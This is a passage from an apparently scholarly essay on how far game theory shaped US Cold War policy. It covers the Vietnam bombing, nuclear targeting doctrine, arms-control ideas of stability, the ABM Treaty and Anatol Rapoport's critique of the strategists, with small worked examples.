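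Kaplan's own account of Schelling's advice is less damning. McNaughton, by then close to McNamara, asked his friend Schelling what kind of bombing would send the right signal. They looked for an activity that North Vietnam could stop, that the United States could see had stopped, and that North Vietnam could not simply resume when the bombing ended. They could not think of one. Schelling did advise that the bombing should last no more than a few weeks. Sent repeats this conversation and calls the campaign "inspired by Schelling", but relies on Kaplan for the advice, so Sent's account does not independently confirm Kaplan's.

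Operation Rolling Thunder, the sustained bombing of North Vietnam, began on 2 March 1965 and lasted three years and eight months. American aircraft flew more than 350,000 combat sorties, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Johnson ignored the time limit that Schelling set, if Kaplan's account of it is correct.

A simple calculation shows why the question that stumped Schelling mattered. Suppose North Vietnam's leaders value winning the war at 10, stopping at 1 and losing at 0, and think they have a 60 per cent chance of winning. Fighting on is worth 6 to them before they subtract the harm from bombing, so they will stop only if they expect that harm to exceed 5. They must also believe that the bombing will end if they comply. American planners did not know how highly Hanoi valued victory, so they could not use the theory to calculate how much bombing would be enough.

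Documents support a connection between this way of thinking and the war. In May 1964 Bundy told Johnson that McNaughton was preparing a plan of graduated action, whose theory was to "strike to hurt but not to destroy" and so change Hanoi's mind. That is Schelling's conception of coercion, and Bundy described it in a secret memorandum rather than a public statement. Similar language continued during the campaign. In *When Narratives Clash*, Cooper repeats an anecdote from the former defence official Townsend Hoopes, in which Secretary of State Dean Rusk compared a five-day pause in May 1965 to a phone call that Hanoi had failed to answer. Summers, in *Lessons*, cites the analyst Stephen Peter Rosen's view that limited-war theory helped persuade McNamara, Bundy and Johnson to treat war as a form of bargaining.

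Other documents give political reasons for bombing. In February 1965 Bundy put the odds that sustained bombing would work somewhere between 25 and 75 per cent. He thought it worth trying even if it failed, because it would weaken the charge that the United States had not done all it could. In March McNaughton gave percentages to American aims in Vietnam: 70 per cent to avoid a humiliating defeat, 20 to keep the country out of Chinese hands, and 10 to give its people a better life. He used the percentages to rank aims in a memorandum, not to solve a game, although they resemble payoffs. By July he was reporting that the situation was worse than a year before, according to a passage of the Pentagon Papers (the Defense Department's secret history of the war) reproduced by Famous Trials.

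Politics also explains the gradual pace. Johnson had campaigned in 1964 on not widening the war, and *Misadventure Revisited* (The Wilson Quarterly, 1983) explains the escalation of 1965 as an attempt to prevent South Vietnam's imminent collapse. *To Hanoi and Back*, an Air Force history published by the Department of Defense, attributes the very limited use of heavy bombers over the North to fear that China would intervene. A president with those worries might well have increased the bombing slowly even if he had never heard of compellence. Clodfelter's *Air Power and Limited War* concludes that the campaign did little to help Johnson achieve a stable, non-Communist South, and that his political controls on the bombing limited its effect.

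Later historians mostly describe Schelling's connection to the bombing more cautiously than Kaplan does. Freedman, in *Social Science and the Cold War*, writes that Schelling influenced Vietnam policy mainly through his friendship with McNaughton. Military Strategy Magazine's *On Schelling and the Fallacy of Positive Doctrines* calls the full extent of Schelling's involvement unclear and presumes that his theory shaped what McNaughton expected of the bombing. Basha i Novosejt and McNulty (2022), in *Tempered by war*, look instead at the military experience of McNaughton and two other officials involved in the escalation. The best-supported conclusion is that Schelling gave vocabulary and a general idea of coercion to a few officials who were already looking for a way to apply pressure. There is no sign that he or anyone else derived the campaign from a model.

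### Carter's targeting directive

President Carter signed Presidential Directive 59 in July 1980. It committed the United States to being able to fight a nuclear war that might last weeks or months, with selective attacks on Soviet political and military targets. This was surprising, because Carter had taken office hoping to reduce nuclear arsenals. Amadae traces the directive to a memorandum that President Nixon signed in January 1974, when James Schlesinger was Secretary of Defense. Schlesinger, who had worked at RAND, wanted limited nuclear options that would leave some valuable Soviet targets untouched, so that the threat to destroy them later would give Soviet leaders a reason to stop.

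In *Computable Rationality, NUTS, and the Nuclear Leviathan*, Amadae (2018) argues that game theory justifies preparing to fight and win a nuclear war and not, as most people assume, mutual assured destruction, because the threat of mutual ruin is not credible. Critics nicknamed the war-fighting posture NUTS, for nuclear utilization targeting selection.

A variant of the deterrence game in which backward induction ruled out a suicidal threat shows how this works. A defender gets 2 from giving way after an attack and 0 from mutual ruin. If the defender also has a limited nuclear reply that is worth 2.5 to it and leaves the attacker with 1, it would rather reply than give way. An attacker who foresees this holds back, because holding back is worth 2. But if the limited exchange has probability e of growing into a general war that leaves both sides with 0, the reply is worth 2.5(1 − e) to the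 defender, which is more than 2 only if e is below one fifth. If escalation is more likely than that, the threat of a limited reply is no more believable than the threat of ruin.

Game theory therefore supports the directive only if one already believes that a nuclear war can probably be kept limited. Amadae rejects that belief and considers victory in such a war impossible. Someone with that view could put a high value of e into the same game and conclude that limited options add nothing, so it is odd to say that the theory requires the policy. The Prisoner's Dilemma doesn't require it either, unless the analyst assumes that each superpower would most like to dominate a peaceful rival.

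The military and political origins are easier to document. American war plans had targeted Soviet forces since long before 1974. Amadae reports that the new element was targeting what the Soviet Union would need to recover after a war. Officials said they no longer targeted the population as such, but attacks on industry would kill enormous numbers of people, and late Carter-era documents show that civilians remained targets. The political scientist Brian Auten explains Carter's change of mind differently, arguing that Carter's advisers came to see Soviet power more realistically while in office. Amadae replies that they adopted Schlesinger's doctrine rather than a set of facts. That may be right, but it would show only that the policy came from Schlesinger, not whether he got it from game theory.

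### Did game theory shape nuclear strategy?

O'Neill calls the widely held belief that game theory shaped nuclear strategy a myth. The sociologist Irving Louis Horowitz had suggested that game theory became the "operational codebook" of Kennedy's administration, and the historian Lawrence Freedman wrote in his standard history of nuclear strategy that until the mid-1960s a serious strategist had to use matrices. O'Neill objects that this standard would exclude Brodie, Kaufmann, Wohlstetter, Henry Kissinger and Herman Kahn, the best-known writer on fighting a nuclear war. Hedley Bull, a scholar who knew the strategists well, wrote in 1967 that most of them made no use of game theory and could not have explained it.

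O'Neill looked for solved game models in the classical literature and found only two published examples, a 1958 deterrence model by the political scientist Morton Kaplan and the small matrices in Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). Schelling's matrices were elementary, and other authors did not build on them for years. Most substantial game models of international strategy appeared in the later 1960s, when the main tenets of nuclear strategy were already in place. This is strong evidence that those tenets were not derived from game models, at least not from published ones. RAND's secret reports could in principle contain more models, but historians eager to link game theory to nuclear strategy would have had good reason to cite any that came to light.

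Freedman presented the matrix for the game of Chicken as one that early analysts used, but Rapoport first published it in 1965, so nobody can have deduced a Berlin policy from it in 1961. The metaphor of two drivers on a collision course was already available, and O'Neill acknowledges that Schelling and Kahn used it prominently. The matrix's late date is therefore evidence against the claim that strategists derived policy from formal game theory, but hardly evidence against the claim that its concepts influenced them.

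Roy Licklider's survey of 177 nuclear strategists outside government found only two mathematicians, which suggests that few strategists had the training to solve new games themselves. But this is weak evidence against game theory's influence, because an economist like Schelling could use game theory without being a mathematician, and a lawyer like McNaughton could pick up Schelling's ideas. Brennan estimated that he could count on one hand the Hudson Institute's pages about game-theoretic concepts. That is stronger evidence against conceptual influence, since he was counting discussion of concepts as well as formal models. Still, Hudson was only one institute, and people who absorb an idea don't always mention its source.

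O'Neill also explains how the myth could have spread without being true. Journalists in the late 1940s promised that game theory would show how to exploit the atomic bomb. Von Neumann advised the government on nuclear weapons and missiles, and Morgenstern wrote about defence. Schelling put matrices and strategy side by side in one book, and readers assumed he had derived the strategy from the matrices. In the 1960s opponents of nuclear strategy attacked both it and game theory as abstract and unhistorical, while its supporters praised deductive reasoning in general. O'Neill was a game theorist and had a stake in the matter, because he worried that people would ignore the better models of the 1980s if they thought the theory had already failed. That is a reason to check his evidence, but the evidence holds up well.

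His opponents can concede that American doctrine was not derived from game theory and still make a case that game theory influenced it. Fred Kaplan's *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983) claims that RAND's analysts taught a generation of political and military leaders to think about the bomb as the analysts did. The careers of Kaufmann, Enthoven and McNaughton fit this claim, as do Bundy's memorandum and Schlesinger's targets held in reserve. Amadae quotes the political scientists Christopher Achen and Duncan Snidal, who wrote in 1989 that the power of rational deterrence theory "is conceptual, not mathematical". They credited the theory with influencing American policy from the bomber bases of the 1950s to the missile defences of the 1980s.

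Freedman traces Schelling's ideas to trade policy and the economics of markets with a few large firms, and later described Schelling's relation to game theory as equivocal. Wohlstetter's main contribution was systems analysis. If "rational deterrence theory" includes all of this, it was influential, but much of that influence should be credited to economics and the systems analysis of bombers. Amadae's later chapter has a similar problem. It acknowledges that RAND's staff had become disenchanted with game theory by the 1960s, then cites the Pentagon's Studies, Analysis and Gaming Agency as a sign that the approach survived. That agency ran wargames and simulations, which don't require game theory.

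In *Blind Oracles* (2006), the historian Bruce Kuklick makes a different sceptical argument, that strategists' ideas mostly served to justify decisions politicians had made on other grounds. On this view, even a document full of strategic language may be evidence only of authority, the third kind of influence. Assured destruction fits Kuklick's description fairly well. McNamara presented a decision about how many missiles to buy as a calculation of what deterrence required, while the war plan still targeted Soviet forces.

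Vietnam fits this account less well. Bundy described the graduated plan to Johnson nine months before the president ordered sustained bombing, so he was not defending a decision Johnson had already made. But officials sometimes justify their preferences to one another in advance, and Johnson gave the order only after an attack on American soldiers at Pleiku, when the government in Saigon was close to collapse. Sent lists Kuklick himself among the writers who hold Schelling responsible for the American war in Vietnam.

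## Game theory and arms control, 1958–1985

Several of the strategists who advised on Berlin and Vietnam also worked on arms control, and some of their ideas ended up in agreements between the superpowers. When they began, both governments' declared aim was disarmament. In 1946 the United States had proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have given an international agency a worldwide monopoly on almost all nuclear work and the right to conduct intrusive inspections. The Soviet Union was already building its own bomb and did not want to give it up. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War* (2009), nearly ten years passed before the next serious attempt. Both governments later proposed plans for complete disarmament, but Arms Control Wonk's *Heroes of Arms Control* (2019) describes the steps in each plan as deliberately ordered to be objectionable to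 the other side.

### The surprise-attack conference of 1958

Surprise attack was a narrower problem that frightened both sides. By late 1957 the US Air Force was keeping up to a third of its bombers on fifteen-minute alert, so that they could take off before Soviet bombs hit them. Bombers this ready could also take off by mistake. In April 1958 the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, imagined American bombers launched on a false alarm meeting Soviet bombers over the Arctic, and each fleet concluding that the other side had attacked. The American Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, privately raised a similar worry that month. In July the Soviet government accepted President Eisenhower's proposal for a conference of experts on surprise attack, to meet in Geneva that autumn.

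RAND supplied background papers and some of the American delegates. Adler (1992), in *The emergence of cooperation*, cites the strategist Johan Holst's observation that Western participants in these talks often expected to convince the Eastern side by logical argument. They failed, and the talks came to nothing. But the subject suggested a different kind of arms control, in which two enemies could both become safer from surprise attack without either giving up its weapons.

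### Where the idea of stability came from

Strategists soon called the new aim "stability". Wilson (2019), in *Keynes Goes Nuclear*, traces how the word entered their vocabulary, drawing partly on drafts in Wohlstetter's papers. Wohlstetter had been urging the Air Force to protect its bombers for years without calling the result stable. Schelling's paper on the reciprocal fear of surprise attack reached RAND in April 1958, and Wohlstetter used the word in a lecture in May. In September, while revising *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, he wrote "The balance is unstable", crossed out "unstable", and then wrote that the balance was not automatic and that it took ingenuity to devise a stable equilibrium. Kaufmann, Brodie and Kissinger were soon using the term too.

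Wilson argues that the idea came from neither game theory nor RAND's work on vulnerable bases, although most writers have assumed that it came from one or the other. Schelling wrote the paper in London, before he knew much about RAND's work on protecting retaliatory forces. He began with a game but dropped it, because it led either to a joint attack or to no attack, and he wanted to show fear growing by degrees. He replaced it with a model in which each side keeps adjusting its chance of attacking by mistake in response to the other's. According to Wilson, this model has the same structure as the models of national income that Schelling built in the 1940s as a follower of the economist John Maynard Keynes.

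In a simple Keynesian model, one person's spending is another's income. If people spend 80 cents of every extra dollar they receive, a new dollar of investment raises national income by 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 and so on, for a total of 5 dollars. Economists call this the multiplier. If people spent more than each extra dollar they received, the sum would grow without limit.

Suppose B lets its chance of attacking by mistake rise by half a point for every one-point rise in A's, and A responds to B in the same proportion. An initial one-point rise in A's chance then leads to further rises of a quarter of a point, a sixteenth, and so on, for a total of one and a third points. If each side responded by 1.2 points instead, each rise would be larger than the last. The equilibrium is stable when the product of the two responses is less than 1. Schelling stated this condition in the 1958 paper and called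 the total effect a "multiplier".

The match in mathematics and vocabulary is close enough to make Wilson's case convincing, although Schelling never saw the connection, even when Wilson asked him. In 1964 Schelling also denied that his strategic ideas came from game theory, calling this a reasonable guess but a wrong one. Still, he noted in the paper that a single-shot game between the two sides would have an equilibrium at his stable point. But the game could not show whether the two sides would return to that point after an alarm, which was what he meant by stability.

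Wilson also argues that strategists adopted the idea to justify policies they already wanted. That fits Wohlstetter's use of it, but Schelling's version had implications that few people had wanted before. In 1956 C. W. Sherwin had described a "truly stable state" in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* as one in which a country's own cities and forces are safe and its enemy's are exposed. If Schelling was right, that was one of the most dangerous situations possible, and Americans should want Soviet missiles to be safe as well as their own.

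### Protected missiles and exposed cities

In the summer of 1960, scholars from Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a study on arms control. That autumn, Schelling wrote in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization* (1960) that the new approach accepted deterrence and tried to make retaliatory forces more secure, less prone to accidents and less in need of striking quickly. He admitted that, oddly, arms control might involve no disarmament, and that weapons able to destroy cities but not enemy missiles might be good for peace, because they gave neither side a reason to strike first. He compared two such forces to an exchange of hostages.

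A small calculation shows why this way of thinking favoured protecting missiles and opposed defending cities. Suppose each side has 200 missiles, and a defence around its cities could shoot down 60. The table gives the number of missiles that would hit the cities of a country that struck first:

| | No city defence | City defence |
|---|---|---|
| Victim's missiles are vulnerable, and 50 survive | 50 | 0 |
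| Victim's missiles are protected, and 180 survive | 180 | 120 |

If the country with the defence waited and its enemy fired all 200 missiles at its cities, 140 would get through. The defence is therefore little use to a country that waits, but it could save one that attacks first and destroys most of the enemy's missiles on the ground. A rival that sees the defence being built has reason to fear an attack and, in a crisis, to attack early itself. It can also build 60 more missiles, which would cancel the benefit and mean that both sides had spent a lot of money for nothing.

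In *An Interview with Robert Aumann* (Hart 2005), Aumann recalled a similar argument about fallout shelters. Around 1960, game theorists warned that Soviet leaders could see American shelters as aggressive, because a government planning to attack would want to protect its people from retaliation.

But the bottom row of the table weakens the case against defences. If missiles are well enough protected, a modest city defence is wasteful but doesn't make a first strike attractive. The calculation also leaves out a single missile launched by accident, which a defence might stop. Maurer (2018), in *The Purposes of Arms Control*, reports broader objections. Some scholars doubt anyone can sort weapons into stabilising and destabilising kinds. Others think nuclear weapons deter war so strongly that the exact make-up of each arsenal hardly matters.

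Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin developed the new approach in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). They gave arms control three aims: avoiding a war that neither side wants, reducing the costs and risks of the arms competition, and limiting the violence if war comes. Arms control could include unspoken understandings and unilateral steps as well as treaties, and could even mean having more of some weapons. They argued that this was possible because the relationship with an enemy was "not one of pure conflict and opposition". That phrase describes a non-zero-sum game in plain English, but people can arrive at the idea without a payoff matrix.

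Epicenter's *The Power of Restraint in the “Golden Age” of Arms Control* recounts that in the autumn of 1960 Schelling and Halperin discussed draft chapters of the book with a seminar that included Bundy, Kaysen, the economist Walt Rostow, Henry Rowen of RAND and the lawyer Abram Chayes. All five soon joined the Kennedy administration. Schelling remembered getting the book to officials within two weeks of the inauguration.

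### The hotline

In June 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up a direct communications link, later known as the hotline. Schelling had been thinking about such a link while studying how false alarms and other mishaps might play out. According to The Harvard Crimson, he claimed that Harvard's Center for International Affairs, where he worked, pressed the idea on Rostow and Rowen, who persuaded the American negotiator at Geneva to propose it.

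Schelling gave this account of his own influence years later. The proposal may well have reached Geneva this way, but the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had also given both governments an obvious reason to accept it, since messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev had taken hours to arrive.

The hotline makes sense if the superpowers are in an assurance game. In the version with the −10 payoff, each side holds back only if it is more than 92 per cent sure that the other will. A prompt explanation of a stray bomber might keep the other side's confidence above that level. But a message can't fully reassure a rival, because a government preparing to attack would also want its rival to hold back and would send the same message. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, promises don't help, so the line would be useless for preventing an attack.

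### A theory for the disarmament talks

A government's proposals may also give away its secrets. The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, founded in 1961, paid game theorists to study this problem. In 1964 the agency hired Mathematica, a Princeton consulting firm founded by Morgenstern and the mathematician Harold Kuhn, to analyse inspections. A larger project on the Geneva disarmament talks followed in 1965. The team included Aumann, Michael Maschler, John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, and Richard Stearns joined a little later. Harsanyi and Selten shared a Nobel prize with Nash in 1994.

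Aumann and Maschler noticed that American and Soviet arms control negotiators met repeatedly, like players in a repeated game. But neither government knew how many weapons the other had, so neither could be sure what an agreement would be worth. Each American proposal might also reveal something about the American arsenal that the Soviets could use in later rounds. Aumann and Maschler therefore studied repeated games in which not every player knows which game they are playing.

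Suppose one side has a secret advantage in either bombers or submarines, and its rival thinks the two equally likely. In each round, the first side presses its claims on one type of weapon and the rival guards against one. The first side wins a point from the rival if it presses its claims on the type in which it has the advantage while the rival guards against the other. Otherwise neither side gains.

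If the first side always presses its real advantage, it wins half a point on average in the first round. The rival then knows the secret and guards against the right weapon for the rest of the game, so the first side wins nothing more. If the first side ignores its secret and tosses a coin in every round, it wins an average of a quarter of a point per round, or 25 points over 100 rounds.

Sometimes it's better to let the secret out. Suppose the secret is a weakness in one type of weapon, and the first side loses a point whenever it exposes that type and the rival probes it. If the first side tossed a coin to decide which type to expose, it would hide the weakness but lose an average of a quarter of a point per round. It can avoid losses by never exposing the weak type, though the rival will soon work out why.

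The main theorem covers zero-sum games in which only one side knows the secret. Let p be the rival's estimate of the chance that the secret concerns bombers, and let u(p) be what the informed side can earn per round if it ignores what it knows. In a very long game, the informed side's best average is the height at p of the lowest concave curve that never falls below u. A concave curve never dips below a straight line joining two of its points. In the first example, u(p) is p(1 − p), which is already concave, so the informed side should conceal everything. In the second, u(p) is −p(1 − p), which is below zero between p = 0 and p = 1. The lowest concave curve that never falls below it is a flat line at zero, which the informed side reaches by revealing everything. For some other shapes, the best strategy is to reveal part of the secret by slightly favouring one move, which shifts the rival's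 estimate but leaves some doubt.

Aumann summed up the result by telling Hart that in the long run "you cannot use information without revealing it". In a short game, a player may profit from a secret before the rival infers it. Sorin explains in *Reviews and Comments* that this extra profit per round shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of rounds.

The Geneva talks were more complicated than the theorem because both sides had secrets and both could gain from an agreement. When both sides have secrets, an infinitely repeated zero-sum game may have no value, meaning no single payoff that one player can guarantee itself and the other can prevent it from exceeding. In the non-zero-sum case, the researchers found situations in which cooperation would benefit both players but could not occur in equilibrium, because the players lacked information and trust and could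 cheat. This result is discouraging for arms control but useful, because it identifies an obstacle that goodwill alone won't remove.

There is no sign that any negotiator used these results. Aumann told Hart how the project arose and how the mathematics later developed, but named no diplomat who had applied it. Officials at the agency may have read the reports, which Mathematica delivered between 1966 and 1968, but other people had trouble finding them. Hart remembers game theorists passing around bootleg copies, and in 1978 Sorin could get three of the reports only from a colleague. Aumann, Maschler and Stearns published the work as a book in 1995. It won a prize that year, and the citation, reproduced in INFORMS's *Michael B. Maschler*, praised its profound influence on economic thinking.

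### The ABM Treaty

While Mathematica's team worked on its theorems, Johnson and McNamara were trying to open talks with the Soviets on anti-ballistic missiles, or ABMs, which shoot down incoming missiles. Johnson was paying for the Vietnam War and new social programmes and didn't want an expensive race in missile defences. He also feared that conservatives would punish him if the United States alone limited its defences. The Soviets at first refused to negotiate, and by the time they agreed, he was about to leave office.

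President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed the ABM Treaty in Moscow in May 1972. It banned nationwide missile defences and allowed each country two sites, later reduced to one. A five-year agreement signed at the same time froze the number of offensive missile launchers. The two agreements fitted the theory of stability well, since they left each country's cities open to retaliation.

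Adler credits this to an *epistemic community*, a network of experts who share beliefs about cause and effect and whom governments recognise as authorities. Nobody had experience of nuclear war, so leaders had to base their expectations on theories and abstract models. In Adler's account, American experts developed the idea of arms control, the US government chose it as the basis for negotiations, and it then spread to the Soviet Union. Adler describes the community as several factions that disagreed on some points but had enough in common to oppose their rivals.

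The careers of the Cambridge seminar's members support the first part of this account. Schelling also claimed that people from the Harvard centre had turned McNamara against ABMs through several of his subordinates. Gerard Smith, who headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency under Nixon, argued for a ban because defences would upset the strategic balance. His argument matched the theory of stability almost word for word.

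But others in the government disagreed with Smith. Maurer shows that the Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, and his deputy, David Packard, wanted missile defences because they thought American technology was better. In 1969 they proposed Safeguard, a system with twelve main sites. The Senate split 50–50 on the first phase in August, and the vice-president broke the tie. Laird and Packard concluded that Congress would not pay for the full system soon, so they decided to hold the Soviets to the same low level. In April 1970 the United States offered to limit each side to one or two bases at most, and the Soviets accepted the principle at once.

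When Congress later seemed willing to fund more sites, the Pentagon tried to back out. In 1971 it demanded four American sites for every Soviet one, and American negotiators later came down to two for one before settling for equality. Laird and Packard also secured permission for testing and a clause that let either country withdraw. They could support the treaty because they saw it as a way to hold back the Soviets until American technology and politics were ready for a larger defence, while Smith's allies could support it because they wanted a permanent ban on a dangerous weapon.

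Cameron (2020), in *What History Can Teach*, puts more weight on politics outside the government. Opposition to the Vietnam War had grown into a revolt against Cold War military spending, and Safeguard was an early target. Senate critics objected to its cost and doubted that it would work, while operations researchers disputed the calculations. By late 1970 Nixon had little to show for his promises of peace in Vietnam or his approaches to China, and he needed a success. He privately doubted the merits of the arms agreements, but told Congress that they reduced the causes of fear, a phrase close to Schelling's reasoning.

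Cameron also places the treaty in a longer effort by both superpowers to preserve their position. The 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere helped keep West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 was meant to stop them from spreading further. On this view, strategic stability was one of several aims.

The evidence fits a combination of the two accounts better than either one alone. The experts made a ban on defences respectable and gave Smith an argument for it before Nixon needed a treaty. Congress and the Vietnam War explain why Nixon and the Pentagon accepted limits they would otherwise have resisted. Adler's claim about the Soviet Union is harder to check. Soviet leaders accepted quickly in 1970, as one would expect if they had adopted the American theory or if they simply feared better American technology. Maurer calls the evidence on their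 motives limited and mixed. Nothing in the negotiations over the number of bases suggests that either government chose that number by solving a game-theoretic model.

### Schelling's complaint

In the winter of 1985, Schelling published "What Went Wrong with Arms Control?" in *Foreign Affairs*. Relations between the superpowers were terrible, and new treaties seemed unlikely (Arms Control Wonk, 2013). Schelling thought the trouble had begun earlier. In his view, the 1972 agreements had served stability, but arms control had since "gone off the tracks". Negotiators were arguing about how many weapons each side could have and neglecting the features that made a first strike more or less tempting, such as the accuracy, speed and readiness of missiles, whether they could be recalled after launch, and how many warheads sat on a single target.

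The last of these had become important because both countries had put several warheads on each missile. Suppose each side has 1,000 missiles in silos, and a warhead has a 60 per cent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. With one warhead per missile, an attacker that fires everything destroys 600 missiles and has none left, while the victim has 400. With three warheads per missile, the attacker can destroy the same 600 by firing a third of its force, which leaves it with about 667 missiles to the victim's 400. Both cases start with the same number of launchers on each side, so a freeze on launchers would not prevent this change.

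The 1972 agreement had this gap. It allowed the Soviets more launchers, and the Nixon administration reassured its critics that the United States would still lead in warheads, with about 3,200 on multiple-warhead missiles when the agreement expired in 1977. Schelling saw such improvements as a failure to pursue the purpose of arms control. Cameron replies that American presidents had never pursued stability alone. They kept improving their missiles partly to convince West Germany and other allies that the United States would still defend them, which gave those allies less reason to build their own nuclear weapons.

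## Anatol Rapoport's critique, 1959–1965

While Schelling was working out what makes a nuclear balance stable, the mathematician and game theorist Anatol Rapoport was coming to think that strategists misunderstood what mathematics could do for them. Rapoport, best known today for tit for tat, a simple rule for repeated games, explained game theory in *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960) and used it to argue against the nuclear strategists in *Strategy and Conscience* (1964). He also wrote a Scientific American article on the theory's limits, *The Use and Misuse of Game Theory* (1962). According to the summary printed with the article, he believed that game theory could not solve the problems of human conflict, but could teach people what they must do to solve them rationally.

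Kopelman recounts Rapoport's career in *Tit for Tat and Beyond*. Rapoport left Russia as a boy, trained as a concert pianist in Vienna and took a doctorate in mathematics at Chicago in 1941. During the war he was a liaison officer between the American and Soviet air forces in Alaska, where he gave Soviet pilots instructions in Russian from a control tower. In 1955 he moved to the University of Michigan and began to work on war and peace. He and the economist Kenneth Boulding helped found the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, which first appeared in 1957 and published some of Schelling's early papers.

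### Fights, games and debates

In his 1960 book, Rapoport divides conflicts into three kinds. In a *fight*, each side reacts to the other without planning. In a *game*, each side pursues its goals rationally within fixed rules. In a *debate*, each side tries to change how the other thinks.

Rapoport's model of a fight came from Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker. Tomas Rangil (2006), in *The Making of a "Science of War and Peace"*, recounts that Rapoport and Boulding learned of Richardson's work at Stanford in the mid-1950s, when Richardson's son brought microfilms of it there. In Richardson's model of an arms race, a country arms faster when its rival has more weapons and slower when its own weapons become a burden. Let x and y be the two countries' stocks of weapons. Leaving aside constants for old grievances, the first country's stock grows at the rate ky − ax and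 the second's at the rate lx − by. The race settles down if ab is greater than kl and escalates without limit if it is smaller. Schelling's 1958 model of false alarms has the same condition, since it is stable only when the product of the two sides' responses is less than 1.

Rapoport proposed that each side in a debate restate the opponent's position to the opponent's satisfaction, then look for the conditions under which it is true. In *Remarks on Anatol Rapoport's Paper* (1961), a critic replied that these principles were hard to apply even between individuals, and cited Rapoport's own comments on the critic's work as proof. The example was a jibe, but the difficulty is real. At the 1958 Geneva conference on surprise attack, Western experts expected to persuade the Eastern side by logical argument and failed. But they were arguing their own case, and neither side tried Rapoport's method.

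### Probabilities without frequencies

An analyst usually compares two risky policies by multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability. Rapoport objected that nobody knew the probability of nuclear war, and that a strategist who put a number on it was only reporting a feeling. An insurer can estimate the risk of fire by counting fires among thousands of similar houses, but no war between two nuclear powers had ever happened.

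The short record of the nuclear age supports Rapoport. *Strategy and Conscience* appeared fifteen years after the first Soviet bomb test. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1 per cent a year, the probability of fifteen years without one would have been 86 per cent. At 5 per cent a year it would have been 46 per cent, and at 10 per cent a year, 21 per cent. No one could tell from those fifteen years which of these risks the world had been running. Yet a decision may depend on smaller differences. In the assurance game with the −10 payoff, a government should hold back only if it is more than about 92 per cent sure that its rival will too, and Kennedy could not have learned from any archive whether to be 90 or 95 per cent sure.

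A good reply to Rapoport is that a probability can stand for a degree of belief. Many statisticians use it this way, and Leonard Savage had given the practice a rigorous basis in 1954. An official who refuses to estimate the chance of an attack still has to decide whether to keep the bombers on alert, and either decision is a bet on how likely an attack is. Some parts of the problem also have frequencies, because engineers can count missile failures and false alarms. But Savage's rules only make one person's beliefs consistent with each other, so two analysts who follow them can differ by a factor of ten about the risk of war and have no way to find out who is right. Rapoport was therefore right that nobody should present such numbers as measurements, though he was wrong if he meant that they are meaningless.

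The objection also applies more strongly to decision theory than to game theory. O'Neill points out that the founders of game theory developed minimax strategies and equilibria to avoid having to assume probabilities for an opponent's moves.

### Payoffs for a catastrophe

Game theorists avoid assumed probabilities only by relying more heavily on payoffs, and Rapoport thought these were no better founded. What is the loss of a hundred cities worth, compared with the loss of Berlin? Simpson (2018), in *Game Theory and Peace Research*, explains Chicken as Rapoport taught it in his classes, with two drivers called Sam and Ivan and made-up scores:

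| | Ivan swerves | Ivan drives on |
|---|---|---|
| Sam swerves | 1, 1 | −10, 10 |
| Sam drives on | 10, −10 | −100, −100 |

If Ivan drives on with probability q, Sam can expect 1 − 11q from swerving and 10 − 110q from driving on. The two are equal when q is 1/11. If both drivers independently drive on with that probability, they crash one time in 121. Making the crash ten times worse, at −1,000, lowers q to 1/111 and the crash rate to one in 12,321. Changing one invented payoff therefore makes the predicted crash about a hundred times less likely, without any new information about Sam or Ivan.

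The advice to commit first doesn't depend on such numbers, because it follows from the order in which each driver ranks the four outcomes. Rapoport's argument undermines the percentages but not the ranking. It therefore affects only strategists who used percentages, and most never assigned payoffs at all. Goldhamer, Marshall and Leites had come close to what Rapoport feared when they polled their RAND colleagues to find out how Soviet leaders valued the outcomes of a war.

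### Too many answers

In a two-person zero-sum game, a cautious player can choose the strategy with the best guaranteed result, and two players who do this will be in equilibrium. In the problem of the two air bases, looking for the best guaranteed result and looking for an equilibrium both led to an expected loss of 0.75. Rapoport stressed that this agreement does not hold in other games.

In the table for Sam and Ivan, the worst that can happen to Sam is −10 if he swerves and −100 if he drives on, so if he is cautious, he swerves. Ivan reasons the same way, and both survive with 1 point each. Simpson reports that Rapoport considered this a perfectly rational solution. But it isn't an equilibrium, because if Sam is sure that Ivan will swerve, he can get 10 by driving on. A player who looks for an equilibrium finds three, counting the one in which both drivers choose at random, and has no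 rule for choosing among them.

Herman Kahn suggested that a driver could win a game of chicken by throwing the steering wheel out of the window where the other driver could see it. He recognised that the other driver might do the same. Rapoport later complained that the lives at stake were practically everyone's, not just those of "two imbeciles", and that a strategist who plans for one side alone is bound to miss this.

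The mathematics of the time supported Rapoport on this point. In 1990, O'Neill still counted methods for selecting among equilibria as recent inventions. Schelling didn't really disagree with Rapoport. He explained that people coordinate through *focal points*, outcomes that stand out so clearly that each person expects the other to choose them. Petrovskaia's *On a Militaristic Conception of International Conflict* (1968), a Soviet critique that RAND had translated, retells his example of two parachutists who land apart with identical maps and no agreed meeting place. Most people in their position would go to the one house on the map. The payoffs don't favour the house, so a theorist who considers only the payoffs can't predict that the parachutists will meet there. Tomas Rangil argues that Rapoport and Schelling both started from frustration that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory had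 too little psychology in it.

Rapoport's charge that strategists mistook the Cold War for a zero-sum game is harder to defend. A 1970 essay on his work in the New York Review of Books presents this as one of his main charges. It doesn't fit Schelling, whose theory was about enemies with a common interest in avoiding war, or McNamara's plan to spare cities. Rapoport was more careful in a passage from *Strategy and Conscience* that Petrovskaia quotes. He acknowledged that strategists had been forced to recognize the non-zero-sum side of the struggle since the end of the American nuclear monopoly, and that practically all of them now wrote that nobody could win a nuclear war, but he complained that some of them went on to explain how to win one.

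### Two meanings of "rational"

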